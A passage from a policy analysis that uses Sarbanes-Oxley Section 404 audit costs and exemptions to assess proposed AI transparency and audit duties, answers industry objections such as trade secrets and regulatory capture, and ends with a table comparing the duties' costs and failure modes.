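A closer comparison is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on that assessment. An AI audit would similarly assess a developer's claims about safety.

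*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, studied 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. When a company grew too large for the exemption from the outside audit, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all companies. Representative Ann Wagner told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that the requirement could cost small companies more than $1 million a year, as Ho reported for Thomson Reuters. Survey data GAO analysed suggest that auditors' fees are almost half the total cost of Section 404. Doubling the median increase to estimate the total gives less than $500,000, so Wagner's figure probably describes an expensive case.

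The burden is proportionally heavier for small companies. According to 2006 figures reported by Fox News, the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest. The research organisation RAND found that audits cost small firms proportionally more even before the law, and that the difference widened afterwards, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

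Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay complying with Section 404. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this delay to help separate the law's effect from other influences on companies at the time. It found that Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small firms. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2007) found that some companies below the $75 million line had an incentive to stay there. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just under a compute threshold.

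The evidence on benefits is weaker. GAO looked at 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts. Among those exempt from the outside audit, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. But every company in the sample had made an error, so the figures can't show how many errors audits prevent.

AI audits would probably cost more than Section 404 audits at first. Accountants have agreed standards and thousands of trained staff, while AI auditors have few of either. The cost of Section 404 audits fell for companies of all sizes after 2004, and in 2007 the body that oversees auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. A similar body for AI could reduce costs in the same way.

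### The industry's objections

The most common objection concerns trade secrets. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2024), Stout argues that forced disclosure could reveal secrets and open new routes for cyberattacks. The Center is a research group generally sceptical of regulation. Confidential disclosure to auditors and regulators addresses most of this objection, which does not apply to a log of when a model changed.

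Stout also thinks the market already punishes faults. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s, and Google quickly switched off the feature. But Google reacted because anyone could see the pictures. Customers can't see whether test questions were in the training data or whether a company monitors its internal agents, so they can't punish a developer for either. Stout's advice to regulate proven harms rather than speculative risks is also hard to follow when the developer has the evidence.

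Companies also worry that rivals would copy them or use regulation against them. Stout notes that firms sometimes lobby for rules that raise their competitors' costs. Closed-model companies could do this by calling for expensive tests that a small open developer can't afford, and open-weight companies could do it by calling for duties from which they are exempt. Rules that only established companies have read, like the White House's review framework, give those companies a similar advantage. Publishing the rules and charging companies in proportion to revenue would reduce the problem.

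The demand for a level playing field is strongest against duties that apply only to closed models. An American company that had to document its tests while DeepSeek didn't could fairly object, since DeepSeek's customers can't see its tests either. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) goes further, arguing that developers should choose their own degree of openness. Duties that apply to open and closed models alike would allow that. A developer could keep its weights private but would still have to answer questions about its data and incidents.

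SIIA, an industry group representing about 375 software and information companies, asked in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) for rules based on risk and not on openness alone. It also conceded that closed models are generally less transparent, which makes it harder for outsiders to find and correct biased data and coding faults. On that view, a risk-based law should count the difficulty of checking a model as one of its risks.

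### Comparing the main duties

The costs in the table are rough, and apply to a large developer unless stated otherwise.

| Duty | Missing scrutiny it replaces | Cost | Main failure | Hardest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data | Authors and customers learn the main sources | Little to write; more risk of lawsuits | Vague descriptions | Anyone with secret data, open or closed |
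| Technical documents for regulators | Officials can compare claims with records | Up to about €360,000 a model | Nobody reads them | Small developers |
| Outside audit | An expert examines weights, data and internal records | From about €100,000 for basic tests to millions | The developer controls the auditor or the report | Small developers, unless a levy pays |
| Protection for independent researchers | People the developer didn't choose can test the model | Low | Covers only black-box testing | Whoever runs the interface |
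| Public log of changes | Customers learn when a model or filter changed | Low | Missing entries | Whoever runs the interface |
| Reports on internal use | Officials learn about models that outsiders can't reach | Mostly staff time | Nobody verifies them | Developers that keep powerful models internal |
| Government inspection | Officials get access without the developer's consent | Staff time; possibly large losses from delay | Secrecy hides mistakes and favouritism | Closed developers |
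| Disclosure of evidence in court | Injured people get records they need to prove a claim | Record-keeping, legal fees and compensation | The developer has deleted the records | Commercial developers that run their own models |
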